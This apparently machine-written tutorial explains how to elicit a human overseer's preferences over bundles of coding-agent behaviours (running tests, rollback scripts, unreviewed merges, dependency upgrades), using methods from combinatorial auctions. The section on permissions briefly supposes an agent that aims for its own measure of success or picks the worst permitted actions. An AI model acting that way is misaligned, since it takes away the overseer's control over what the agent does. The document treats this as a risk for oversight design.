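# Eliciting human overseers' preferences over bundles of AI behaviours through iterative queries

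## Why behaviours have to be judged in bundles

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking questions, usually a few at a time, and choosing each new question based on the earlier answers. Economists and computer scientists developed many of its methods for auctions. These methods are also relevant to the newer problem of deciding which of many possible actions an AI system should take on someone's behalf. Here, the overseer is the person who decides, and a behaviour is anything the system may do or leave undone, such as merging code without review or running the tests first.

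Merging unreviewed code and running the full test suite are hard to judge separately, because merging unreviewed code after a full test run is different from merging it with no checks at all. The overseer therefore has to judge bundles, meaning sets of behaviours that occur together. With n behaviours, each either included or not, there are 2^n bundles, counting the empty one. The overseer's valuation, v, assigns each bundle a number for its worth. The empty bundle is worth zero, and a negative number means that the overseer would rather the system did nothing. At the start v is unknown, and even the overseer has never written it down. The task is to find the bundle with the highest value, or one close to it, within a limited number of questions. Four behaviours make 16 bundles, which an overseer could judge in one short sitting, but twenty make 1,048,576, which would take about two years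 of nonstop work at one bundle a minute.

Behaviours have to be judged in bundles because the value of a bundle can differ from the sum of its parts. Behaviours can be complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values, or substitutes, worth less. If values always added up, one question about each of the n behaviours would be enough. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, illustrate both cases with shoes. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth a good deal together and very little apart, while a second pair adds little for someone who needs only one.

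Much of the software for supervising AI agents asks about one action at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. These are the company's own usage figures, and they do not prove that bundling causes the difference. Most single prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic points out, and a user may reject a plan to get one detail changed. Still, users object much more often when they see the steps together than when they are asked about them one at a time.

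### Four behaviours of a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has just written a change to a program. It has four further options: running the full tests (T), writing a rollback script to undo the change (R), merging the change into the main code without human review (M), and upgrading the program's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on (U).

All four are part of ordinary software work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that AI agents had opened on GitHub. About 61% received no review, and a human took part in reviewing only about 16%. Human-written pull requests often went unreviewed too. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 35% of the human-written ones received no review, compared with 29% of the agents'. *Comprehension Audits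 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged code in open-source AI research projects. It found that humans reviewed roughly 80% of the code without signs of AI authorship, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between that code and AI-written code. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor.

Rollbacks are common enough too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from agents and people and found that maintainers reverted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human code.

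Upgrades are riskier than they look. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 203 upgrade tasks, and the best solved 100. In every task the new version broke existing code, so the failure rate of about half doesn't apply to everyday upgrades. Luo and colleagues also note that test suites can miss such breakage, citing a Spotify report of an automated upgrade that passed the existing checks and then failed in production.

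None of these studies includes a valuation, so the table below shows one for an imaginary overseer, in arbitrary points. The diagonal cells show the value of each behaviour alone, and the other cells show what each pair adds or takes away when both behaviours occur.

| | T | R | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | −1 | +7 | +4 |
| R | | 1 | +3 | 0 |
| M | | | −6 | −4 |
| U | | | | −1 |

A valuation with one term for each behaviour and one for each pair is a pairwise model. The TM term is large because a test run catches much of what a reviewer would have caught. The TU term is there because tests show many of the faults that an upgrade causes, and the RM term because a bad merge does less harm when a script can undo it. Tests and a rollback script guard against the same bad change, so the second guard is worth slightly less once the first is in place (TR). An upgrade inside an unreviewed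 merge is worse than the two risks taken separately (MU). TR and MU are both substitutes by the definition above, although only MU is dangerous.

Adding up the terms gives the value of every bundle:

| Bundle | Single terms | Pair terms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| U | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| TR | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| TM | −4 | +7 | 3 |
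| TU | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| RM | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| RU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MU | −7 | −4 | −11 |
| TRM | −3 | +9 | **6** |
| TRU | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| TMU | −5 | +7 | 2 |
| RMU | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| TRMU | −4 | +9 | 5 |

Suppose the overseer judges each behaviour separately. The overseer includes T and R, which have positive values, and leaves out M and U, which have negative values. The agent ends up with TR, worth 2, when TRM was available at 6. All four answers were correct, but the overseer still lost 4 points because the value of merging without review (M) depends on what else the agent does. Adding M lowers the total by 10 points if the agent is otherwise only upgrading dependencies, but raises it by 4 if the agent has run the tests and written the rollback script. No set of four separate scores can therefore be added up to reproduce this table.

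When the overseer is asked about one behaviour at a time, it helps to remind them of what the agent is already going to do, but the result then depends on the order of the questions. Asked about T, M, R and U in turn, the overseer accepts the first three (gains of 2, 1 and 3) and refuses the upgrade, which would lower the total by 1. The agent arrives at TRM, worth 6. Asked about T, U, M and R, the overseer accepts the tests and then the upgrade (gains of 2 and 3), but refuses the merge, which would now lower the total by 3. The rollback script makes no difference, so the agent arrives at TU or TRU, worth 5. Nobody notices the missing point, because each step was right given the ones before it.

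TRM leads by so little that TU and TRU would be better choices if the overseer had overstated the TM term by more than a point. How much effort to put into getting such a term right depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be.

### Regret, and asking in rounds

The regret of a choice is the value it loses against the best alternative, so TR has a regret of 4 and TU a regret of 1. Computing these figures requires knowing the whole valuation v, and then there is no need for more queries. While v is still partly unknown, the useful quantity is maximum regret, which is the most a choice could lose under any valuation consistent with the answers so far.

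Suppose two candidates remain, TR and TRM. The overseer has valued TR at 2 but has said only that TRM is worth between −3 and 6. Choosing TR could turn out up to 4 points worse than choosing TRM, while choosing TRM could turn out up to 5 points worse than choosing TR, so a cautious chooser takes TR. If the overseer then answers that TRM is worth at least 3, the cautious choice becomes TRM, because it is now certain to be worth more than TR.

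Each such question is a query. It may ask what a bundle is worth, or which of two bundles is better, and there are other forms. The general procedure for asking them, which Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, trace back to work by Conen and Sandholm, is a short loop. It starts from whatever information is already to hand. In each round the questioner either stops and settles the outcome, or picks some queries, collects the answers, updates the information and goes round again. For an overseer the loop has these steps:

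1. Choose a model, that is, an assumption about the shape of the valuation. The pairwise model is one, and it needs ten numbers here instead of fifteen.
2. Ask a query.
3. Update the model with the answer.
4. Show the overseer the provisional bundle, the one that the current model recommends.
5. Take corrections, and treat them as further answers.
6. Stop if another question is unlikely to be worth the trouble, and otherwise return to step 2.

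In the example, every pair term starts at zero and stays there until an answer shows otherwise. Four queries about the single behaviours give 2 for T, 1 for R, −6 for M and −1 for U, so TR has the highest predicted value, 3. The overseer values TR at 2, which fixes the TR term at −1. The model predicts −4 for TM, but the overseer values it at 3. This raises the prediction for TRM to 3. The overseer values TRM at 6, which fixes the RM term. After seven queries the provisional bundle is TRM, which is the right one, but the answers don't yet prove it. The overseer hasn't been asked about upgrades combined with any other behaviour, so TU could still be worth more than 6.

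It may never be necessary to learn the rest of the table. Blum and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which needs only the best outcome, from ordinary machine learning, which tries to recover a function. In their example, a collector will pay $100 for a complete set and at most $50 for any set with a piece missing, while a rival would pay at most $50 for the complete set. The collector should get everything, whatever the exact prices of the partial sets. Likewise, the overseer need not decide whether MU is worth −11 or −50. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed by theory and experiment that the share of all valuation information an automated questioner has to collect shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Their result concerns allocating goods among bidders and does not automatically carry over to a single person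 judging an AI system.

### From bidders to overseers

Auctioneers dealt with the bundle problem long before theorists studied it. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, describe an old custom in estate sales, where the auctioneer sells the pieces one by one, then invites bids for groups of pieces, and sells a group together if the bid for it exceeds the sum of the bids for its pieces. Later auctions of trucking routes and radio spectrum faced the same problem on a larger scale. A trucker's cost for one load depends on the loads on other routes, and a mobile operator may value licences in two neighbouring cities at more than the sum of their separate values, since customers like to roam between them. Universities face the same problem when they allocate course places, one of the cases in *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022).

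Much of the early research on combinatorial auctions focused on computing who should win, given the bids. Parkes (2004) argued in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that getting the bids had become perhaps the main bottleneck. There are many possible bundles, and valuing even one takes work. An airline bidding for landing slots, for example, has to solve a scheduling problem to learn what a given combination is worth. Auctions in rounds reduce this work by showing provisional prices and winners, so that bidders can focus on the bundles that still matter. The same reasoning supports showing an overseer a provisional bundle of behaviours early.

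Methods made for bidders need checking before they are used on overseers, because there is usually only one overseer and nobody has to divide anything. The auction literature does include similar cases. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, mention a shopping agent that must know its user's preferences in order to act for her. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, study a closer case, the bid taker, who runs an auction and chooses among its possible outcomes. The bid takers they describe care about more than cost, for instance about delivery dates or the number of winners, so they judge whole outcomes on several grounds at once, much as an overseer does.

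There is also no seller, and no money changes hands. In an auction, money gives all bidders a common unit, and payments can remove the gain from misstating a value. Blum and colleagues describe a standard way to do this, which is to charge each winner for the value the other bidders lose because that winner took part. A lone overseer has no rival to outbid and so has no such reason to lie. Honest answers can still be wrong or careless, and no payment rule fixes that. If several overseers with different aims share one system, they again have a reason to exaggerate.

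The deepest difference is that adding a behaviour can do harm. Parkes, like most of this literature, assumes free disposal, which means that adding something to a bundle never lowers its value, because a bidder can throw away what is not wanted. This is reasonable for radio licences but not for an agent's behaviours. Adding M to the empty bundle lowers the value from 0 to −6, and adding U to the best bundle lowers it from 6 to 5. Under free disposal, a single overseer who faced no prices could allow everything, since the bundle of all n behaviours would never be worse than any other. The definition of a valuation does not need the assumption, and the survey *Gross Substitutability* leaves it out, but some of the tools depend on it. The neural network that Maruo and Kashima use to estimate bidders' values has only non-negative weights, so that its estimate cannot fall when a bundle grows.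 They tested it on simulated spectrum bidders, where that restriction makes sense, but it could not fit any of the negative values in this overseer's table.

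## Choosing a model of the overseer's values

The model determines how much one answer reveals about other bundles. If it has no structure, learning that TM is worth 3 reveals nothing about TRM, so the overseer has to judge every bundle. A model with too much structure can't represent some of the overseer's real preferences, however many questions the overseer answers. Several models fall between these extremes, but most of the flexible ones assume free disposal, which the overseer's preferences in the example violate.

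### Adding up single behaviours

An additive model gives each behaviour i one weight, w(i), and adds up the weights of the behaviours in a bundle S:

v(S) = Σ w(i), over every i in S

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) write in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that this is the usual choice in practice because a person can judge each attribute on its own. They cite earlier research showing that people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

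Two comparisons prove that no additive model fits the coding agent example. The overseer prefers TM to T. In an additive model, TM is worth w(T) + w(M) and T is worth w(T), so w(M) must be positive. But the overseer also prefers the empty bundle, which is worth 0, to M, which is worth w(M), so w(M) must also be negative, which is a contradiction. The proof uses only the order of the bundles, so it holds whatever unit the overseer uses and however rough their numerical values for the four bundles would have been.

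Braziunas and Boutilier state the general condition for an additive model in terms of lotteries. Suppose a coin flip decides what the agent does. In the first lottery, heads gives TM and tails gives nothing. In the second, heads gives T alone and tails gives M alone. Both give each behaviour an even chance, so an overseer with additive values would be indifferent between them. The overseer in the example would strongly prefer the first, which averages 1.5 points, to the second, which averages −2. An additive model is valid exactly when the person is indifferent between all such pairs of lotteries.

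### Adding pairs and larger groups

The pairwise model adds a term for each pair:

v(S) = Σ w(i) + Σ w(ij), over every behaviour i and every pair ij in S

The same two comparisons no longer conflict. They now require w(M) < 0 and w(M) + w(TM) > 0, so w(TM) must be positive and larger than the harm M does alone. The questioner has learned that T and M are complements without asking for any numbers.

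A pairwise model cannot represent an effect that appears only when three behaviours come together. A stricter overseer might think that a test run and a rollback script together make an unreviewed merge safer, but that neither does so alone. For this overseer, the TM and RM terms are both zero. If the other terms stay as in the table, the model predicts −4 for TRM, however much the overseer likes it.

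A k-wise model allows terms for groups of up to k behaviours, so k = 1 gives the additive model and k = 2 the pairwise one. When k equals the number of behaviours, the model can fit any valuation. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005) showed in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* that bidders with k-wise preferences can communicate them efficiently as long as k is fixed.

Some models allow interactions among large groups of items but restrict the kind of interaction. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a bidder who wants medical patents, where each medicine requires a particular set of patents and has its own value. The bidder's valuation is a sum of terms such as a·x1x2 + b·x2x3x4, where each x is 1 if the bidder holds that patent and 0 otherwise. A term can include any number of patents, but all terms are positive, so the model can represent complements but not substitutes.

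They also study tree-shaped formulas in which each item appears only once. A SUM node adds its inputs, a MAX node takes the largest, and an ALL node adds its inputs if none is zero and otherwise gives 0. The formula ALL(2x1, MAX(10x2, 4x3)) gives 12 for items 1 and 2, 6 for items 1 and 3, and 0 for items 2 and 3. An ALL node would suit the stricter overseer's view that a merge needs both safeguards. But the item values in these formulas are positive, so M alone could not be worth −6.

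### Grouping behaviours that interact

A k-wise model makes room for every group of a given size, including groups that the overseer knows to be unrelated. Generalized additive independence (GAI) lets the questioner choose the groups. It assigns the behaviours to factors, which may overlap, and adds up one function for each factor:

v(S) = u1(S1) + u2(S2) + … + um(Sm)

Here Sj is the part of the bundle that lies in factor j, and uj can be any function of Sj. One factor per behaviour gives the additive model, while a single factor containing every behaviour gives a table with a separate value for each bundle. Braziunas and Boutilier argue that most realistic problems fall between these two extremes.

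In the example, R and U are the only pair with a zero term, so the two factors {T, R, M} and {T, M, U} are enough. Both factors contain T and M, so their functions aren't unique. The 7 points for TM can go into either function or be split between them, and every bundle still gets the right total. A factor therefore has no definite value by itself, so there is no use asking the overseer for one.

Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by measuring everything from a fixed reference outcome. If the empty bundle is the reference, the example becomes:

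v(S) = v(S within {T, R, M}) + v(S within {T, M, U}) − v(S within {T, M})

The last term subtracts the value that the first two both count. For TRMU the formula gives 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, which matches the table. The overseer never has to judge R and U together, because the formula gives the values of all four bundles that contain both. This saves little with four behaviours, but with twenty, split into factors of three or four, the overseer could answer nearly every question while thinking about only a few behaviours.

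*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas, 2012) builds an elicitation procedure from such local questions. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that a few questions about complete outcomes are still needed to put the factors on a common scale.

GAI's weakness is that someone has to choose the factors beforehand. If the rollback script turned out not to restore the old dependencies, R and U would interact, and a model with these two factors could not represent that interaction.

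### Scoring qualities with the Choquet integral

Overseers may care less about the behaviours themselves than about what they achieve, such as how safe the result is and how much time it saves. Each bundle then gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of these criteria. The Choquet integral combines the scores using a capacity, μ, which assigns a weight to every set of criteria. The capacity is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the full set, and never falls when a criterion joins a set. The formula is:

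C(x) = x(1)·μ(X(1)) + Σ [x(i) − x(i−1)]·μ(X(i)), for i from 2 to n

Here x(1) to x(n) are the scores in increasing order, and X(i) is the set of criteria whose scores are at least x(i). The lowest score counts in full, because the bundle reaches that level on every criterion. Each increase from one score to the next counts in proportion to the weight of the set of criteria that reach the higher score. If the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights, the result is an ordinary weighted average.

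*Personalized bundle recommendation using preference elicitation and the Choquet integral* (Robbi, Bronzini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with food bundles. One bundle scores (1, 0) on shipping from a single warehouse and on low carbon footprint, another scores (0, 1), and a third scores (0.55, 0.4). No weighted average ranks the third bundle highest, because it beats the first only if the warehouse weight is at most about 0.47 and beats the second only if that weight is at least about 0.52. A Choquet integral with a capacity of 0.1 for each criterion alone and 1 for both together gives the third bundle 0.415 and the other two 0.1 each.

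Their main study used products from an online shop for local food in Trentino, in northern Italy. They scored bundles on three criteria: the share of products in the same warehouse, the share needing the same kind of storage (refrigerated or not), and how similar the products were in weight. Their capacity for environmental friendliness was:

| Criteria met | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Same warehouse | 0.25 |
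| Same storage | 0 |
| Similar weight | 0 |
| Warehouse and storage | 0.75 |
| Warehouse and weight | 0.5 |
| Storage and weight | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

Robbi and colleagues then fitted the best weighted sum they could find to these scores. Its coefficients were 0.87 for the warehouse, 0.13 for similar weight and 0 for storage. In 1,000 simulations, they removed random products from stock and used each model to pick a bundle. The weighted sum often missed the best available bundle in every production area, and more than half the time in some.

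Robbi and colleagues defined friendliness by a Choquet integral and then checked whether a weighted sum could match it, so the design partly settled this result in advance. The study shows how much worse a simple model can do when interactions are real, but it isn't evidence that shoppers' preferences have this form. The friendliness score can also be rewritten as 0.25·x1 + 0.5·min(x1, x2) + 0.25·min(x1, x3), where x1 is the warehouse score, x2 storage and x3 weight. This has one single-attribute term and two pair terms, so a pairwise model for graded scores would have been enough.

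In a second experiment they simulated five customers, each with their own capacity, including a healthy eater and a buyer who wanted the smallest possible environmental footprint. Starting with no knowledge of a customer, their method needed between 2 and 11 comparison queries to recommend a bundle with zero regret, while randomly chosen queries hardly reduced regret.

For behaviours that are either present or absent, every score is 0 or 1 and the Choquet integral of a bundle equals its capacity. It can then represent any interaction, but adding a behaviour can never make a bundle worse, so M cannot have a negative value. The Choquet integral suits an overseer better when the criteria are qualities such as safety, where the overseer always prefers a higher score.

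### Listing bundles, and what may be thrown away

A list of bundles can also serve as a model. In an XOR bid, which gets its name from "exclusive or", a bidder lists some bundles with their values and can win at most one of them. Any other bundle is worth as much as the best listed bundle inside it:

v(S) = the highest v(B) among listed bundles B contained in S

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) note in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* that XOR bids can represent any valuation with free disposal. But the list of bids can get very long. An overseer who values bundles by adding up positive weights for ten behaviours would have to list all 1,023 non-empty bundles, because each is worth more than any smaller bundle it contains.

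An XOR bid also cannot represent the example if the bundles are the behaviours the agent carries out, because the agent can't discard a merge afterwards. Of the 32 ways to add one behaviour to a bundle in the example, 11 lower its value. In all 11, the added behaviour is M or U, since adding T always raises the value and adding R never lowers it.

Permissions are different, because an agent doesn't have to use them. Suppose the overseer permits a set A of behaviours and the agent performs whichever part of it serves the overseer best. The permission set is then worth its best subset:

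p(A) = the highest v(S) among bundles S contained in A

Under this assumption, free disposal holds. Permission to merge is worth 0 rather than −6, since the agent would not use it. Five listed bundles then describe the whole example: T at 2, R at 1, TM at 3, TU at 5 and TRM at 6. Permitting all four behaviours is worth 6, because the agent would perform TRM and skip the upgrade.

Huang and colleagues describe a standard way to find an entry for such a list. The method starts with a bundle and tries removing each item in turn, leaving out only those whose removal doesn't change the value. If the starting bundle permits everything, removing T lowers the value from 6 to 1, and removing R or M lowers it to 5. Removing U doesn't change the value, so the new entry is TRM at 6.

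The same overseer's two valuations can need different models. The pairwise model fits the valuation of performed behaviours exactly, but for permissions, the single and pair terms within {T, R, M} add up to only 3, so the model needs a three-way term of 3 to reach 6.

Valuing permissions this way requires trusting the agent to know which bundle the overseer would choose, to aim for that bundle rather than for its own measure of success, and to carry it out without mistakes. The next table compares three assumptions about what an agent does with its permissions.

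| Permitted | Uses all of them | Best subset | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| TR | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TU | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| TRM | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| TRMU | 5 | 6 | −11 |

Suppose, very crudely, that the agent picks the best permitted subset with probability q and otherwise the worst. On average, permitting TR is then worth 2q, TU 6q − 1 and TRM 12q − 6. TR is the best permission set when q is below 25%, TU from there up to about 83%, and TRM above that. Permitting everything is worth less than permitting TRM unless q is 100%, when the two are equal. So the overseer should permit unreviewed merges only when quite confident in the agent, even though TRM is the best bundle. Permitting the agent to merge only after it has run the tests and written the rollback script would remove much of this risk, because that condition rules out M and MU.

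### Neural networks that can only go up

Monotone-value neural networks handle the same valuations as XOR bids but don't store a list. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, designed them for auctions. The network takes in a bundle as a row of ones and zeros, x, and passes it through several layers:

v(x) = W(K)·φ( … φ(W(1)·x + b(1)) … ), where φ(z) = min(t, max(0, z))

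The weights (the entries of every W) are zero or positive, and the biases (the entries of every b) are zero or negative. The function φ replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above t with t. Adding a behaviour therefore never lowers the output, and the output for the empty bundle is always 0.

A single unit with t = 1 shows how the network represents interactions. If two behaviours each have a weight of 1 and the bias is −1, the unit outputs 1 only when both are present, so they are complements. With a bias of 0, it outputs 1 for either behaviour and still 1 for both, so they are substitutes. Weissteiner and colleagues proved that such networks can represent exactly the valuations that have free disposal and assign zero to the empty bundle.

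*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses a version for items with several copies. It divides the number of copies in a bundle by the number available. A questioner could do the same for permissions with a limit, such as up to five merges a day.

Weissteiner and colleagues compared their monotone networks with ordinary ones on simulated spectrum auctions. Each network learned from the values of some bundles and then predicted the values of others. The measure of fit was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For a national bidder in one market with 18 licences, the monotone network reached an R² of 0.62 after learning from 50 bundle values, and the ordinary one reached 0.20. In a simpler market of the same size, both reached about 0.99 with 50 values. In a market with 98 licences, neither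 predicted well from 10 values, and the monotone network's R² ranged from −0.06 to 0.18 depending on the type of bidder.

Assuming free disposal helped most when the valuation was complicated and answers were scarce, as is usually the case with an overseer. But the simulated bidders were designed to have free disposal, and an overseer can't freely discard a behaviour once the AI has performed it.

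Weissteiner and colleagues also suggest penalising negative weights during training, instead of forbidding them, when values are almost monotone. The network can then learn that an addition does harm if the evidence is strong enough. In the example, it would make more sense to require non-negative effects only for T and R and leave those of M and U unconstrained.

### Bounds on values and limits of judgement

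A "bounded" valuation can mean three unrelated things. It can refer to an interaction limit, such as the rule in a pairwise model that no more than two behaviours interact; to value bounds, where the questioner knows only that a bundle is worth between, say, −3 and 6; or to a limit on what the overseer can work out. An overseer who can't settle on a figure for TRM may have values that involve a three-way interaction, but even an overseer with a simple pairwise valuation may be unable to add up its ten terms for TRMU.

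Hudson and Sandholm store value bounds in a graph. Each bundle is a node with a lower and an upper bound, and an arrow from one bundle to another means the first is worth at least as much as the second. Lower bounds pass backward along the arrows, and upper bounds pass forward. For example, if TRM is worth at least as much as TM, a lower bound of 3 on TM is also a lower bound on TRM, and an upper bound of 8 on TRM is also an upper bound on TM.

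Free disposal gives an arrow from every set to each of its subsets before anyone has asked a question. Suppose the overseer says that permitting everything (TRMU) is worth 6 and permitting TU is worth 5. The values of TRU and TMU must then lie between 5 and 6, since both sets contain TU and are subsets of TRMU. The values of T and U must each lie between 0 and 5, and the value of every remaining set must lie between 0 and 6.

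Robbi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to capacities. If a customer would rather have a bundle that scores 0.2 on all three criteria than one that scores fully on the first two and zero on the third, the capacity of those two criteria together is at most 0.2, so the capacity of each alone is also at most 0.2.

Performed behaviours have no such arrows at the start. Hudson and Sandholm note that, without arrows, a questioner who asks only for exact values must ask about every bundle, because any unreported value could be arbitrarily high. Comparisons still help because each adds an arrow. Choices at stated prices also give lower bounds, even without free disposal. In *Prices, Bids, Values* (2025) by Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, a bundle that a bidder chooses at given prices must be worth at least its total price, because the bidder could have bought nothing.

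The model can also use bounds on one bundle to set bounds on another. Suppose that every term in the pairwise model is known except the pair term for TM, which the overseer puts between 5 and 9. The bundle TM is then worth between 1 and 5, and TRM between 4 and 8. If the overseer now says that TM is better than T, which is worth 2, the pair term must be above 6. This raises the lower bound on TRM to 5, the value of TU, although the overseer's answer didn't mention R.

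Intervals are also useful when the overseer can give only a rough figure. Hudson and Sandholm proposed letting bidders tighten a bound gradually, and simulated bidders whose estimates improve with effort. A bidder who spends a share d of the full effort on each bound of a bundle worth v gets a lower bound of v·√d and an upper bound of v·(2 − √d). With a quarter of the effort, the bounds on a bundle worth 6 are 3 and 9. The formula fails for harmful bundles such as M, which is worth −6, because it gives a lower bound of −3, which is above the true value. An overseer's estimates would need a different rule, such as a margin of a fixed number of points either side.

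### Finding out that the model is too simple

A flexible model can fit all the answers used to build it and still predict new ones badly. The questioner therefore needs to test it on held-out bundles, which the overseer judges but which aren't used to fit the model. In the example, an additive model fitted to the four single behaviours predicts −4 for TM and −3 for TRM, but the overseer's answers are 3 and 6. These errors of 7 and 9 points are larger than the gap between the best bundle and doing nothing.

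The pairwise model can be tested with a single held-out bundle of three behaviours. If only pairs interact, then:

v(TRM) = v(TR) + v(TM) + v(RM) − v(T) − v(R) − v(M)

The right-hand side is 2 + 3 − 2 − 2 − 1 + 6 = 6, which matches the overseer's answer. If the overseer had said 3, the model would need a three-way term of −3, provided the answers were accurate. To check their accuracy, the questioner can ask about a few bundles twice, some time apart. If the two answers typically differ by 3 points, an error of 3 does not justify adding the term.

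The pattern of a model's errors also helps to show what is missing from it. Robbi and colleagues found two clusters of food bundles that their weighted sum scored about the same, although one was clearly less friendly. Both had similar warehouse and weight scores, but the products in one all needed the same kind of storage, while the other had a storage score of 0.42. If the warehouse and weight scores are both 1, the weighted sum gives both clusters 1, while the Choquet score is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second. Random mistakes by the person answering would not produce two tidy clusters. When the model's large errors for an overseer all involve the same two or three behaviours, the obvious thing to try is adding a term for that group.

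Contradictory answers can expose a bad model without any numbers. The questioner writes each answer as an inequality and checks whether any set of weights satisfies them all. If the overseer prefers TM to T and nothing to M, no weights in an additive model satisfy both preferences, but many in a pairwise model do, so the additive model is at fault. If the overseer instead prefers TRM to TU, TU to TR, and TR to TRM, no valuation can fit the answers because they form a cycle. Adding terms to the model would not help, so the questioner should ask the overseer about the three bundles again.

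Soumalias and colleagues prove that their auction can detect inconsistent reports immediately. But they assume free disposal, meaning that adding an item never makes a bundle worse for a bidder. A check that applied this assumption to behaviours the AI performs would reject the overseer's preference for the empty bundle over M, and so discard the information that merging without review is harmful on its own.

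## Choosing the form of the question

After choosing a model, the questioner must choose a form of question. Every answer rules out some valuations, but the forms differ in how many they rule out and how much work the overseer must do. The forms that rule out the most usually do so because the overseer has done most of the searching through the bundles.

### Asking for numbers

A value query in the example might be: "If the agent runs the tests, writes the rollback script and merges, how many points is that worth to you, compared with doing nothing more?" An answer of 6 gives the equation v(TRM) = 6. In the pairwise model, this determines the sum of three single terms and three pair terms, but not the individual terms. The overseer considers only one bundle, but must score it on a numerical scale and use that scale consistently across questions.

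Some people may find it easier to say how much one more behaviour adds than to value a whole bundle. For example, merging adds 4 points if the agent is already going to run the tests and write the script. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, by Blumrosen and Nisan, calls a question about this added value a marginal-value query. Two value queries can always replace it (here, 6 for TRM minus 2 for TR). Replacing a value query takes one marginal-value query for each behaviour in the bundle. For TRM, the tests add 2, the script then adds 0 and the merge adds 4, for a total of 6. Errors in the individual answers can also add up.

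In a bound query, the questioner asks whether the bundle is worth at least a given number of points. "Is TRM worth at least 4 points?" gives v(TRM) ≥ 4 if the answer is yes and v(TRM) < 4 if it is no. Estimating a value closely this way takes several questions. If the questioner knows only that v(TRM) is between −16 and 16, asking about 0, 8, 4, 6 and 7 in turn can narrow it to between 6 and 7. But often one question is enough. If TU is known to be worth 5, the questioner needs to ask only whether TRM is worth more than 5.

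Blumrosen and Nisan describe the same halving search for bidders. The auctioneer offers one bundle at a price, makes all the others too expensive, and sees whether the bidder buys. With people, the figure in the question may influence the answer. A questioner can check for this by starting high on one occasion and low on another.

### Asking for choices

An overseer can answer a comparison query without giving numbers. When asked "Would you rather the agent ran the tests and merged, or ran the tests and upgraded the dependencies?", the overseer prefers the upgrade, so v(TU) ≥ v(TM). Both bundles contain T, so w(T) cancels in the pairwise model, leaving w(U) + w(TU) ≥ w(M) + w(TM).

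Doubling every value in the overseer's table would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can show that TRM beats TU but not whether the gap is 1 point or 100. The size of the gap doesn't matter if the aim is only to pick the best bundle, but a questioner needs it to estimate how much worse a wrong choice would be.

People also make slips, especially when two bundles are close. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, consider two models of how a person answers. In the noiseless model the person always picks the better option. In the logistic model, the probability of picking A over B is:

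P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))/τ))

A larger τ means noisier answers. If τ is 1 point, the overseer picks TRM over TU 73% of the time and TRM over TR 98% of the time. One mistaken answer would permanently rule out the true valuation under the noiseless model, but under the logistic model it only makes the true valuation look less likely, and later answers can correct for the mistake.

A best-of-a-set query extends the comparison to more than two options. When the overseer is asked to choose among TR, TM, TU and TRM and picks TRM, the questioner learns three inequalities at once. A choice from k options gives k − 1 inequalities but doesn't rank the options that weren't chosen. Vendrov and colleagues simulated users choosing films, with tastes estimated from a public set of film ratings. With two films per question, the better methods took five or six questions to cut regret to about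 a tenth of its starting level. With five films per question, they took three or four, but the simulated user had to consider 15 to 20 films in total instead of 10 to 12.

It helps to include the empty bundle ("none of these") as an option, which Vendrov and colleagues allow for. An overseer may think U is the best of M, U and MU but still worse than nothing. If they have to choose among the three, they will pick U, and the questioner may conclude that upgrading is a good idea. If the empty bundle is also offered, they will pick that instead.

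### Leaving some behaviours out of the question

Comparing whole bundles becomes tiring when each contains dozens of behaviours. A partial comparison query mentions only a few of them. For example, "All else equal, would you rather the agent ran the tests or didn't?" is about T alone. Vendrov and colleagues read "all else equal" strictly, so the answer must be the same whatever the other behaviours are, as long as they are the same in both options.

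This works very well for T. Adding the tests raises the value by 1 to 13 points in all eight combinations of R, M and U, so one easy answer gives eight inequalities.

The same question about M has no correct answer:

| The agent also does | What adding M changes |
|---|---|
| nothing | −6 |
| T | +1 |
| R | −3 |
| U | −10 |
| TR | +4 |
| TU | −3 |
| RU | −7 |
| TRU | 0 |

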